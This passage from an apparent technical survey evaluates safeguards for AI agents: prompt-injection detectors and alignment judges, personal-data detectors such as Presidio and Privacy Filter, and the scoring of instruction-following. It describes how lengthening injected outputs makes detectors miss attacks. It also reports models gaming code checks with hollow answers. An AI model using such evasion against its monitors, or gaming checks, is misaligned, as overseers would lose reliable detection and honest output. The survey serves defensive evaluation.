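A terminal agent faces the same difficulty when a file contains an instruction it needs to follow. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested six injection defenses on tasks where the agent finds both useful and irrelevant instructions. Defenses that clean tool outputs made agents follow fewer irrelevant instructions, but the agents also followed fewer useful ones and completed fewer tasks. With defenses that only add markers or reminders, agents followed more of the useful instructions but also more of the irrelevant ones.

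### Vague requests and honest mistakes

An attacker can also cause harm without diverting the agent from the user's goal. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) describes a false claim about a competing product that leads an agent to install the wrong software. The claim isn't an instruction, and the installation serves the user's stated goal. The agent reasons correctly from a false premise, so even a perfect alignment judge would approve the action.

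A narrow check can also miss errors. *MAS-Guard* (2026) uses one prompt to look for live instructions in tool results and another to decide whether a proposed call advances the user's task. The second prompt doesn't check whether the call has correct arguments, goes to an authorised destination or follows the company's own rules. A refund for order 123 could therefore pass with the wrong amount.

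Many mismatches between an agent's actions and the user's request involve no attacker. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends Daniel $30 when the user asked it to request $30 from him. An agent can also choose the right tool but use the wrong arguments. Or the request may be too vague to act on, as when a user says only to "handle" some overdue tickets and the agent pays them.

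She and colleagues gave 11 language models definitions of these errors and asked each model, in a single prompt, to judge recorded agent runs. On 148 misaligned runs, most of them with vague requests, the models missed 44.3% on average. They missed 32.4% of 62 misaligned runs from WorkBench, a benchmark of workplace tasks. They also flagged 31.2% of 326 WorkBench runs in which the agent had done at least part of its task correctly. Not all of these flags were mistakes, because an agent can guess correctly what a vague request means when it should have asked.

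Error rates varied greatly by model. OpenAI's default judge, gpt-4.1-mini, missed 61% of the misaligned runs in the first set and 48% in WorkBench. GPT-5 missed 2% in WorkBench but objected to 45% of the successful runs there. None of these runs contained an injection, and a transfer to a stranger is surely easier to spot than a wrong guess about overdue tickets, so the results are better evidence of the standard the judges apply than of how well they detect injections. When a request is vague, reasonable people may disagree about which actions follow from it, and a confidence score doesn't resolve that disagreement.

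The models did better when they checked separately whether the tool fits the task, whether each argument can be traced to the conversation and whether the request has only one plausible reading. The share of missed runs fell to 2.1% in the first set and 18.7% in WorkBench, and objections to successful runs fell to 13.0%. On the 34 runs that the researchers had labelled as aligned, the models objected slightly more often than before (14.5% against 10.9%), but the increase was not statistically significant for any model.

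Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTracer*, built a similar check for investigating attacks after the fact. It combines the user's request with stored knowledge about which supporting operations a task normally needs. They ran it on 100 agent logs that contained no injections, and it flagged 38 of the 394 steps. Their manual review found that 25 flags were real departures from the user's request and 13 were errors, an FPR of 3.5% on the 369 legitimate steps. A team that wants to find only injections would count the 25 as false alarms too, but they would be correct for a team that also wants to know when its agent departs from the request.

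Small judges may perform poorly at this task. Mozilla.ai, in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, tested two on about 13,000 function calls, some of them faulty, and neither scored an F1 above 0.5. One of the two, FlowJudge, often changed its answer when the same test was repeated, with a Cohen's kappa between runs of only 0.26 to 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Its developers had not designed it to judge function calls. The larger models that Abbasi and colleagues used for AlignmentCheck were much more consistent, reaching the same conclusion in 97% of repeated calls.

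### Detectors trained on records of tool calls

A small model trained on records of past sessions could replace the judge and would take much less compute to run. Abbasi and colleagues tested several such detectors on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions in areas such as email, banking and coding. The simplest uses ten features of the agent's behaviour, such as the number of steps and the length of the tool outputs. A second adds the number of times the agent called each tool. At a 2% attack rate, this second detector would have a precision of 0.076, so most of its alerts would be false. A third is a GRU, a small neural network that processes the agent's tool calls in order.

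The ranking of these detectors depends on whether they saw the agent's tools in training. To simulate newly added tools, Abbasi and colleagues hid a growing share of the tool names at test time and kept each detector's threshold fixed.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | FPR, all tools known | FPR, no tools known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
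| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| GRU | 0.936 | 0.674 | 5% | 74% |

The best detector becomes the worst as more tool calls use unfamiliar tools, and the ranking starts to change when about half of them do. The GRU represents unfamiliar tools with a placeholder that never occurred in training, so the placeholder's effect on the score is essentially arbitrary. Abbasi and colleagues trained another GRU with a random 20% of the tool names replaced by the placeholder. Its AUROC fell only from 0.943 to 0.794 when they hid every name, and its FPR stayed between 5% and 7%.

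An attacker could also exploit the detectors' reliance on the length of tool outputs. Attacked sessions in AgentDrift tend to have short tool outputs, probably because of how its creators generated the sessions. Adding 1,200 characters to each injected output cut the recall of the detector that uses tool counts from 77% to 3%, and that of the GRU from 68% to 0%. Abbasi and colleagues did not test whether the longer injections would still work on an agent.

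The detectors trained on AgentDrift did about as well as guessing on AgentDojo, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. A word-based detector trained on AgentDojo itself reached 0.996, but the task was easier than it looks because five fixed attack strings appear in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the harmless ones. Six of the eleven published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited report no test that could reveal a failure like this.

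AlignmentCheck did much better on AgentDojo, with an AUROC of 0.930 using Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. It was trained on neither benchmark and doesn't read the attack strings, so it can't have learned to recognise them from the data. The score may still be inflated, because Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it there. The judge also depends on informative tool names. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names in AgentDrift, the judge's AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.765.

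Again, a good ranking was not enough to produce useful alerts. AlignmentCheck flags a session if the judge flags any step. With Llama, it flagged 90% of the hijacked AgentDojo sessions and 17% of the harmless ones. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.096, or more than nine false alerts for every true one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had almost the same AUROC, 0.934, but flagged only 3.8% of the harmless sessions, which would raise the precision to 0.320. But on AgentDrift, the same model flagged 31% of the sessions without a successful attack, and its precision would be 0.054.

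Meta's own figures are better. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks in a private dataset at a false positive rate of 2.5%, which would give a precision of about 0.40 at a 2% attack rate. Meta used a different model, Llama 4 Maverick, and its check normally reads the agent's reasoning, which Abbasi and colleagues had to leave blank. Abbasi and colleagues' figures may understate how well the deployed check works. But nobody outside Meta can examine the dataset, and Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) call the check "still experimental" in *LlamaFirewall*, although Meta uses LlamaFirewall in production.

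## Finding personal data in text

Personal-data detectors usually mark spans, the exact stretches of text that contain a name, an account number or another identifier. An application needs the start and end of each span to mask the data. It often needs the category too, since a company might mask phone numbers but block any message with a tax number. The main detection methods differ in how much of the surrounding text they use.

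### Patterns and checksums

The simplest detector is a regular expression, a pattern that matches text of a fixed form, such as 16 digits in groups of four. Many 16-digit numbers aren't card numbers, so developers often add a checksum, a calculation that every valid number passes. The Luhn check, used for card numbers, doubles every second digit starting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total for a valid number is divisible by 10.

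In 4111 1111 1111 1111, doubling every second digit turns the 4 into 8 and seven of the 1s into 2s, which add up to 22. The other eight 1s bring the total to 30, a multiple of 10, so the number passes the Luhn check. The same calculation on 1234 5678 9012 3456 gives 64, so that number fails.

Only one in ten random strings of digits passes the Luhn check, so it removes most accidental matches with very little computation. But it doesn't use context. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) gives two examples where the check is wrong. "Your order number is 4111 1111 1111 1111" discloses no card, although the number passes. "My credit card number is 1234-5678-9012-3456" counts as a disclosure under the paper's definition, although the number fails. A real card number with one mistyped digit also always fails, yet it reveals the other 15 digits.

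Developers set the scores of pattern detectors by hand. Presidio, an open-source toolkit that Microsoft created, gives a score of 1.0 to any suspected card number that passes the Luhn check, even though a number can pass without belonging to a card. A redaction product from Pdf Tools either rejects a match that fails its checksum or lowers the match's score, depending on a setting.

### Confirmation from nearby words

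Some patterns are too weak to use alone. *Example 6* in Microsoft's Presidio documentation builds a detector for US ZIP codes. Any five-digit number matches the pattern, so each match initially scores only 0.01. Presidio then checks whether the dictionary form of any nearby word is on a list, here "zip" and "zipcode". If so, it adds 0.35 to the score and raises the result to 0.4 if it is still lower. In "My zip code is 90210", the score therefore rises from 0.01 to 0.4.

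The confirming word can also come from outside the text. For example, "My code is 90210" scores 0.4 if the developer passes in "zip" as the name of the database column. This is useful for tool outputs, which often arrive as records with named fields.

With these scores, a threshold of 0.4 simply makes the context word compulsory, and a threshold of 0.5 turns the ZIP code detector off.

Names and places have no fixed format, so Presidio finds them using a language model that has learned to recognise names from examples. The model comes from spaCy, an open-source toolkit.

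### How Privacy Filter labels a text

A token classifier extends this learned approach to every category by labeling each token in a text. OpenAI released one called Privacy Filter in April 2026 as a free download. It has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million for each token, so it can run on a laptop. According to the model card (OpenAI, 2026), Privacy Filter started as a language model trained to generate text. OpenAI then replaced the output layer with one that labels tokens, and changed the model so that each label can depend on the text on both sides of the token.

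The eight categories of personal data are private people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates that identify a person, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Each category has four classes, because a token can begin a span, continue it, end it or form a whole span by itself. A background class covers all other text, so there are 8 × 4 + 1 = 33 classes. In "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St.", if each word is one token, "Ben" begins a name and "Morgan" ends it. The words "lives" and "at" are background, and "12", "3rd" and "St." begin, continue and end an address.

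The model computes 33 scores for every token. Choosing the highest score for each token separately can produce an impossible result, such as a span that ends without beginning. Privacy Filter instead uses the Viterbi algorithm to find the best valid sequence of labels for the whole text:

sequence score = sum of the token scores + sum of the transition scores

A transition is the step from one token's label to the next. At each token, the algorithm keeps only the best path to each of the 33 labels, so it doesn't have to try every sequence of labels.

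Suppose a message includes "call Grace Field", where both parts of the name are also ordinary words. Suppose also that "Grace" scores 2.0 as background, 1.5 as the beginning of a name and 1.2 as a complete name, and that "Field" scores 1.0 as background and 1.2 as the end of a name.

| Labels for "Grace" and "Field" | Neutral settings | With 0.5 added for entering a span |
|---|---|---|
| Background, end of name | Not allowed | Not allowed |
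| Background, background | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Beginning, end of name | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Complete name, background | 2.2 | 2.7 |

With neutral settings, the highest-scoring valid sequence labels both words as background, so the name stays visible. If 0.5 is added to the score for each step from background into a span, the sequence that labels both words as a name scores highest. The change applies throughout the text, so it also masks ordinary words that had only narrowly scored as background.

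Privacy Filter has six such settings instead of a single threshold. Software Mansion's *Interface*, documentation for software that runs the model, explains their effects. Raising the value for staying in the background reduces false positives, and raising the value for entering a span increases recall. Two settings make spans longer or shorter. The last two control the transition from the end of a span to the background or directly to another span.

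This gives developers more control than a threshold does, but it makes comparisons harder because the decoder returns spans without scores. To test Privacy Filter at a fixed false-positive rate, Hsu and Berlin had to build each category's score from the highest probability that any token belonged to it. A similar model, Perplexity's *pplx-pii-masking*, has nine categories and 37 classes, and also gives the whole conversation a single sensitivity score.

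### Privacy Filter's results and limits

OpenAI tested the model on PII-Masking-300k, a set of synthetic texts in six languages, and CredData, a set of computer code containing passwords and keys.

| Test | Precision, tokens | Recall, tokens | F1, tokens | F1, spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | 0.940 | 0.980 | 0.960 | 0.926 |
| PII-Masking-300k, corrected | 0.968 | 0.981 | 0.974 | 0.942 |
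| CredData | 0.747 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.617 |
| CredData, corrected | 0.750 | 0.965 | 0.844 | 0.624 |

The corrected figures exclude false positives that were probably correct detections. GPT-5.4 reviewed the spans in PII-Masking-300k that Privacy Filter had marked but the benchmark had not, and judged that about 10,000 of them should have been labeled. Human reviewers checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with all of them. The correction can hardly lower the score because it covers only spans that Privacy Filter found. Personal data that both the benchmark and Privacy Filter missed still doesn't count as an error.

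OpenAI also measured how much the model depends on clues such as "this is my home landline number". It tested the model on about 1,200 short English texts with the clue before the personal data, a similar number with the clue after it and 1,200 with no clue. The table shows recall.

| Category | No clue | Clue before | Clue after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 96.2% | 100.0% | 97.4% |
| Phone number | 31.8% | 91.9% | 57.4% |
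| Date | 22.0% | 89.4% | 49.6% |
| Address | 21.4% | 41.4% | 36.8% |
| All eight categories | 58.4% | 86.3% | 70.5% |

A detector can recognize an email address by its form, but a phone number without context could be many things. Failing to flag such a number may even be correct, depending on what the application is meant to mask.

The model can also miss personal data when the clue that identifies it is too far away. In another test, a user says that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number and gives the number much later. Recall falls as the distance between the two grows. OpenAI suggests that the training data had too few examples of this kind, but the model's design also limits how far apart they can be. Each of its eight layers connects a token only to the 128 tokens on either side, so information can travel about 1,000 tokens at most. The model accepts 128,000 tokens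 at once, so long texts don't have to be split, but a label still can't depend on the whole of a long text.

Unusual formats cause more errors. Recall was 67% when digits were written as words and 63% when the data contained extra spaces. When letters were spelled out in the phonetic alphabet, precision fell to 27%, partly because "Charlie" and "Oscar" are also names.

Even in the sample email from OpenAI's announcement, the model questionably masks a product's launch date, although its model card limits the date category to dates that identify a private person.

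According to its model card, Privacy Filter doesn't guarantee anonymity. It may miss uncommon names and initials, and may mask public organisations and places. OpenAI recommends keeping human review in sensitive areas such as medicine, law and finance. A company that wants to mask a different set of things has to train the model further, because users can't change the definitions at runtime.

OpenAI's tests in other languages gave mostly good results, with an F1 of 0.878 for Arabic and 0.895 for Russian on synthetic text. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) reports much lower scores from an outside test of how well the model finds people's names in MultiCoNER, a collection of encyclopedic text. The F1 was 0.397 for English, 0.038 for Persian and 0.027 for Ukrainian. Many people in encyclopedias are public figures, whom Privacy Filter is supposed to leave unmasked, so the low scores don't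 show that it misses private names this often. But this exemption can't easily explain why English scored at least ten times higher than the other two languages.

### Language models as detectors

A developer can also prompt a general language model to list all the personal data in a text. The model normally returns each item with its category, and ordinary code then searches the original text for the same words to find their position. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) used this method because language models are unreliable at counting characters. If the model changes a spelling or invents a name, the search finds nothing to mask.

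Such a list has no score unless the developer requests one in the prompt. Without a score, the developer has no threshold to adjust and has to change the prompt or the model to get fewer false positives.

Language models can use the most context, which helps them detect incomplete identifiers. Vats and colleagues tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. For shortened forms, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number, recall was 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 78% for GPT-4.1 and 2% for Presidio. Claude also had the highest overall F1, at 0.636, compared with 0.512 for Privacy Filter and 0.195 for Presidio.

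Which model finds personal data better depends on the text. In Uppala's tests, GPT-4o scored 0.702 and Privacy Filter 0.464 on medical questions, but on AI4Privacy, a collection of synthetic texts with many kinds of identifiers, Privacy Filter scored 0.855 and GPT-4o 0.543. Privacy Filter can also run on a company's own computers, whereas using a hosted language model means sending the personal data to its host.

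### What counts as a correct span

These scores also depend on how closely the detector's span must match the correct one. Suppose the correct span is "12 3rd St." and the detector marks only "12". Exact matching requires the same start and end, so this is an error. Partial matching accepts any overlap if the category is correct. Vats and colleagues also report fuzzy matching, which requires the overlap to cover at least half of the shorter span. The shorter span here is "12" itself, so the detector passes, although masking only "12" would leave the street visible. Scoring each token separately gives the detector credit for one of the three tokens.

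The choice between partial and exact matching can change which detector scores highest. On REDACT, GLiNER, a model that takes the names of the desired categories as part of its input, scores lower than Privacy Filter under partial matching but higher under exact matching.

| Detector | F1, partial matching | F1, exact matching |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.145 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.293 |
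| Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.171 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.558 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.602 |

Privacy Filter evidently finds many identifiers but marks their boundaries differently from REDACT. One likely reason is that REDACT has separate categories for parts of a name, while Privacy Filter marks the full name. Exact matching would count this difference as an error, but it would be harmless for masking.

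A comparison between detectors is fair only if they are all scored by the same rule. Uppala reports that XLM-RoBERTa, an older and smaller model, overtakes Privacy Filter on AI4Privacy after training on about 500 labelled examples, with an F1 of 0.888 against 0.855. But Uppala required exact spans from Privacy Filter and accepted overlapping ones from XLM-RoBERTa, which could explain such a small gap. XLM-RoBERTa's lead is more convincing with the full training set, where it reached 0.961.

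The most direct measure of masking is whether any personal data remains. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports a leak rate, the share of messages in which at least one true identifier is still readable after masking. A message counts as a leak even if only one identifier is missed, so this rate can be much higher than the share of identifiers missed.

Missing an identifier is often worse than masking a harmless word, and for this reason some developers prefer F2 to F1. With TP for correct detections, FN for missed identifiers and FP for false positives, the two measures are:

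F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP)

F2 = 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP)

F1 gives misses and false positives equal weight, while F2 counts each miss as heavily as four false positives. In Uppala's results, Privacy Filter had a precision of 0.638 and a recall of 0.490 on financial text, compared with 0.324 and 0.818 on medical questions. F1 is therefore higher for the financial text (0.554 against 0.464), but F2 is higher for the medical questions (0.63 against 0.51).

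OpenAI used both measures to choose operating points for Privacy Filter. The four-to-one ratio is only a convention, though, and it gives a missed first name the same weight as a missed bank account number. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026), which compares detectors for personal data in models' written reasoning, includes a risk-weighted F1.

### What counts as personal data

Benchmarks also differ on which text a detector should mark. SPY, the source of Uppala's medical questions, labels only information about the person who wrote the question. If the writer names a doctor and the detector marks the name, that counts as a false positive. REDACT labels placeholders such as "[NAME]" as obfuscated identifiers, but OpenAI intends Privacy Filter to ignore placeholders.

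A detector can quickly learn a new policy on what counts as personal data. In OpenAI's own test, Privacy Filter had a token-level F1 of 0.545 on SPY. This rose to 0.879 after further training on 1% of SPY's training data, and to 0.962 with 10%. The model could probably already recognise most of the names and numbers, and the training taught it which ones SPY counts.

Hsu and Berlin studied this problem on a larger scale. They wrote a definition for each of 12 categories, such as passport numbers and bank accounts. Each definition covers what belongs in the category, how much evidence the text must contain, where the span begins and ends, and how to handle unusual cases. They then used GPT-5 Mini to apply the definitions to 77 public datasets, which produced about 1.12 million training examples.

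The same method produced a second set of labels for two benchmarks. In AI4Privacy, the original and new labels differed most for credit cards, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and tax numbers. In these five categories, 59% to 86% of the texts labelled positive in at least one set were positive only in the original set.

One of these texts is "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" AI4Privacy labels it as containing a passport number, but nothing else in the sentence suggests a passport. This is typical of the texts that are positive only under the original labels. Just 0.24% of them contain a word that names the category, such as "passport", compared with 54.2% of the texts that are positive under both sets of labels.

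The new labels aren't always better. Hsu and Berlin had two other language models review a sample of the removed labels, and these models agreed with the removal in 68% and 72% of cases. Some of the remaining cases had numbers in a distinctive national format, such as Swiss social security numbers, which arguably need no further context. On Nemotron, the other benchmark, the new labels mostly added positives. Nemotron had labelled web addresses but not the IP addresses inside them, and the reviewing models agreed with almost all of these additions.

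Hsu and Berlin trained a small detector on the new labels and compared it with three others. They set each detector's threshold on 100,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT, so that the detector falsely flagged at most 0.1% of them in any given category. The table shows some of the resulting recall figures, first under the new labels and then under the original ones. A dash means the detector has no matching category.

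| Category and benchmark | Hsu and Berlin | NVIDIA GLiNER | Fastino GLiNER2 | Privacy Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport, AI4Privacy | 96.7% / 74.0% | – | 82.5% / 19.7% | – |
| Social security, AI4Privacy | 92.3% / 23.7% | 49.4% / 12.6% | – | – |
| Phone, AI4Privacy | 90.4% / 79.7% | 80.8% / 74.3% | 93.5% / 88.6% | 94.8% / 95.3% |
| Email, AI4Privacy | 99.9% / 100.0% | 98.3% / 98.3% | 98.2% / 98.3% | 99.0% / 99.0% |
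| IP address, Nemotron | 98.6% / 99.9% | 72.1% / 99.5% | 65.2% / 92.2% | – |

Each pair of figures comes from the same texts, threshold and predictions, so only the labels differ. Fastino's detector finds more than four in five passports under one set of labels and one in five under the other. A buyer who saw the lower figure might reject the detector, even though it was right to ignore "YV9022888".

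Hsu and Berlin's detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons under the new labels and 9 of 14 under the original ones. The new labels gave it an advantage because GPT-5 Mini had applied the same definitions to the detector's training data, the test texts and the WildChat conversations.

The detector's 74% recall under the original passport labels is not clearly a strength, because at most 41% of those labels meet the new definition. A detector that followed the definition perfectly would have at most 41% recall. To reach 74%, this detector must have flagged more than half of the passport texts that the definition excludes. The limit of 0.1% on WildChat doesn't prevent this, because ordinary conversations seldom contain unexplained strings that look like passport numbers. A company whose messages often contain order codes could see many more false flags.

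False-positive limits set for each category also add up. With 12 categories, each limited to 0.1%, as many as 1.2% of conversations could have at least one false flag.

Detectors also put personal data in the wrong category. One German sentence in AI4Privacy is a request for a card number to pay diploma fees. NVIDIA's detector labels the number as a tax number, and Fastino's labels it as a phone number. These mistakes do no harm if the application masks every category, but if it only logs phone numbers, Fastino's label would leave the card number unmasked.

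### Messy messages

Most of these benchmarks contain tidy text. In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) compared three detectors on 100 clean texts and 560 messy ones. They wrote templates with features such as typing errors, missing punctuation, abbreviations and mixed languages, then filled them with invented personal data. One template produces texts like "my name is jonh smth i live in san franciso". They counted a detection as correct if it had the right category and overlapped the personal data at all. They tested each detector only on the categories it supports, which for spaCy are names and locations.

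| Detector | Recall, clean text | Recall, messy text | Precision, messy text |
|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy | 0.853 | 0.706 | 0.676 |
| Presidio | 0.893 | 0.780 | 0.744 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model | 0.917 | 0.787 | 0.920 |

Even the best detector missed 21.3% of the identifiers in messy text. Precision barely changed for any detector, so a team that monitors only false flags wouldn't notice the missed identifiers.

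The detectors had different weaknesses. Presidio found every social security number and IP address, because its patterns don't depend on the surrounding text, but it missed email addresses written as "john at gmail dot com". Qwen found every phone number but only 78% of names, while spaCy found 95%. In 14 of the messy texts, Qwen's answer was not in a readable format, so the application would have had nothing to mask. Zafar and Nowaczyk recommend running all three kinds of detector and combining the results, but they didn't test this, and the combined results would also include the false positives from all three.

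Some of the 21.3% that Zafar and Nowaczyk treat as exposed personal data would have been masked anyway. Qwen often labelled card numbers as social security numbers, and it often included a city in an address instead of marking it as a separate location. Both errors count as misses, although masking would still hide the data. Many of the missed locations were also invented names such as "Kellieborough", which are harder to recognise than real cities. However, any overlap counts as a detection, even when part of an identifier stays visible. The figure is good evidence that messy text lowers recall, but not a reliable estimate of how much data would leak.

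### Numbers in maths lessons

False positives can be the larger problem when harmless text resembles personal data. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, MathEd-PII, from 1,000 online tutoring sessions. They tested Presidio with two spaCy models. It had a precision of 0.254 and a recall of 0.747 with one model, and a precision of 0.230 and a recall of 0.781 with the other. About three in four of the spans it marked were therefore not personal data.

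Most of the errors came from fractions and other numbers that look like dates. With the first spaCy model, Presidio wrongly marked 3,386 spans as dates in a benchmark that contains three real ones. It also wrongly marked 344 spans as driving licence numbers and missed both real ones. Masking these spans would remove much of the mathematics that makes the transcripts useful to researchers.

Based on the published counts, turning off the date and driving licence detectors would raise precision from 0.25 to about 0.70 and lose at most three correct detections. Precision would still be well below that of the best language models, but the change requires no new detector, only a decision about which categories the application needs.

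Presidio also missed many names. It found the name in "hey Olivia" but not in "hey olivia", and students often type without capitals.

The best language model in the study, Gemini 3 Pro, had a precision of 0.888 and a recall of 0.764 when its prompt indicated whether each message came from a part of the lesson with a lot of mathematics. Its F1 was 0.821 with this information and 0.818 with a basic prompt, although Zhou and colleagues emphasise the value of the more detailed prompts. Nearly all of the improvement over Presidio came from using a language model.

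The comparison may favour language models somewhat. The tutoring company had already masked the transcripts, so a language model judged which of the masked items were really personal data and invented replacements for them. It also looked for names that the company had missed. Researchers reviewed its work on a sample of 100 sessions and refined the prompt, but most of the labels depend on a language model's judgement. This can't account for thousands of false dates, but it makes the smaller differences between detectors less certain.

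## Scoring whether an output followed its instructions

A guardrail for instruction adherence needs the system prompt and the user's request, and often the rest of the conversation, whereas a personal-data detector can work from the text alone. It usually splits the instructions into single requirements, checks each one with code or an LLM judge, and combines the verdicts into a score.

### From instructions to requirements

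Suppose the online shop's system prompt sets four rules for its support agent, and a customer asks the agent to cancel order 123 and say when the money will arrive. The agent replies politely and promises a refund, but the order is 45 days old.

| Requirement | Source | How to check it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 120 words | System prompt | Count the words | Pass |
| Ends with the case number | System prompt | Compare the text | Pass |
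| In the customer's language | System prompt | Language-identification software | Pass |
| No refund on orders over 30 days old | System prompt | LLM judge | Fail |
| States when the money will arrive | User | LLM judge | Pass |

The judge can find the failure only if it also receives the date of the order, which is in a tool output. The list of requirements can also be wrong, and if it omits a requirement, no later check will catch a violation of it. An operator can split the system prompt into requirements once and review the result by hand, but software has to split each user's request as it arrives.

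Code is the better choice for any instruction it can check, because it is fast and gives the same answer every time. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements can all be checked by code. The requirements fall into 25 types, such as a minimum word count, a required keyword or an answer in JSON.

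Even these checks make mistakes. If an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, a simple text comparison misses it because of the formatting marks. IFEval therefore has a loose check as well as a strict one. The loose check removes the first line, the last line and the formatting marks in every combination, and passes the output if any of the eight resulting versions passes. It can wrongly pass an output that is too long, because removing the first line may bring it under the limit. The choice between the two checks depends on how the output will be used. An introductory "Sure, here it is:" does no harm in an email draft, but it can crash a program that expects only JSON.

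Code checks can also pass an answer with no substance. In an example from *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026), the reply had to contain exactly five numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passes the check. Three LLM judges gave this reply an average of 2.00 out of 10 for how well it answered the request, compared with 9.33 for the model's reply without the number rule. Among the frontier models in the study, those that met more of the code-checked requirements tended to answer less well.

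Training a model to pass such checks can make this worse. Across five model configurations, training that rewarded only the code checks raised the average share of prompts passed from 27% to 45%, but the quality rating fell from 4.5 to 3.0. The list of requirements should therefore include "Answers the request", especially if a developer tunes the model or its prompt to improve the guardrail's score.

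*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses code to check format, vocabulary and sentence length, and GPT-4o-mini to judge requirements such as giving a reason for every claim. The code gives a score from 0 to 1 and the judge gives one from 1 to 10. The paper converts both to a pass or fail at the halfway mark, so an output that only half meets a requirement can count as following it. On 250 responses, the judge's agreement with two human experts was 0.82 and 0.83, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.94.

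### Three ways to combine the verdicts

The shop's reply met four of its five requirements, missing only the refund rule. It fails if it must meet all five, and it scores 80% if the score is the share met. If the score is a weighted sum, with the refund rule worth 60 points and each other requirement worth 10, the reply scores 40 out of 100.

When an output must follow every instruction to pass, it becomes less likely to pass as the number of instructions grows. On IFEval, GPT-4 followed 83.57% of the instructions in 2023 but followed every instruction in 76.89% of the prompts. The gap is small because the prompts contain about 1.5 instructions on average. If a model had an independent 83.57% chance of following each of ten instructions, it would follow all ten about 17% of the time.

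A judge's errors add up in the same way. If it wrongly fails 5% of the requirements that an output meets, and these errors are independent, the rule will flag about 40% of fully compliant outputs with ten requirements. The share passed is much less sensitive to a single error, but it gives a missing case number and a forbidden refund the same weight.

Cloudera's *LLM judge in Guardrails* describes a weighted sum for checking a model's final reply. By default, harmlessness is worth 50 points, following the system prompt 30 and relevance to the user's question 20. A high score is good here, so the software blocks replies that score below the threshold. A harmless and relevant reply that completely ignores the system prompt scores:

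50 + 0 + 20 = 70

Cloudera's default thresholds are between 70 and 75, depending on the judge. This reply passes at a threshold of 70, but the software blocks it at 75. It would pass at 75 if the judge gave it 5 of the 30 points for following the system prompt.

In general, failing one criterion alone blocks an output only if that criterion's weight is greater than 100 minus the threshold. Relevance has 20 points, so it can't block a reply alone at either threshold. The two criteria for tool calls have 50 points each, so a complete failure on either blocks the call. Harmlessness needs its own criterion because an output can follow its instructions and still do harm, but adding its score to the others lets points for harmlessness offset points lost for not following instructions.

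A gate avoids this problem. In the evaluation described in *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred language models, a reply scores zero if it is in the wrong language, incoherent or very repetitive, however many explicit instructions it follows. The shop could treat its refund rule as a gate and score the other requirements by the share passed. This is probably the best default for a guardrail, because nobody has to decide how many missing case numbers are as bad as one forbidden refund, and only a few requirements can block a reply by themselves.

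### A judge that always answers "yes"

The combined score can't be better than the verdicts it combines. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven LLM judges on 141 instructions with 653 requirements in total. A small language model wrote the responses, and people labelled each requirement "yes", "partial" or "no". One instruction is to write two grammatical sentences without the letter "e". Both sentences in the response are grammatical, but the second includes "near a lone tree", so the label for avoiding "e" is "no".

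People labelled 555 requirements "yes", 65 "no" and 33 "partial". A judge that always answered "yes" would match 85% of these 653 labels, but it would be useless as a guardrail because it would never flag an output.

Macro-F1 reveals the problem because it gives each label equal weight. For "yes", the constant judge has 555 correct answers, no misses and 98 false positives, so its F1 is 1,110 / 1,208, or 0.919. Its F1 is zero for "no" and "partial", so its macro-F1, the average of the three, is 0.306.

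The table compares this constant judge with some real judges. "Reasoning" means the model worked through the problem before answering. The last three columns show how often verdicts changed when they should have stayed the same.

| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Changed in repeated runs | Changed with reworked prompt | Changed with reworked response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.850 | 0.306 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
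| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 0.858 | 0.598 | 6.6% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 0.828 | 0.637 | 5.2% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 0.809 | 0.616 | 14.7% | 8.6% | 7.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 0.848 | 0.603 | 14.1% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 0.822 | 0.585 | 2.9% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.853 | 0.529 | 24.2% | 6.3% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.770 | 0.441 | 35.4% | 10.5% | 4.5% |

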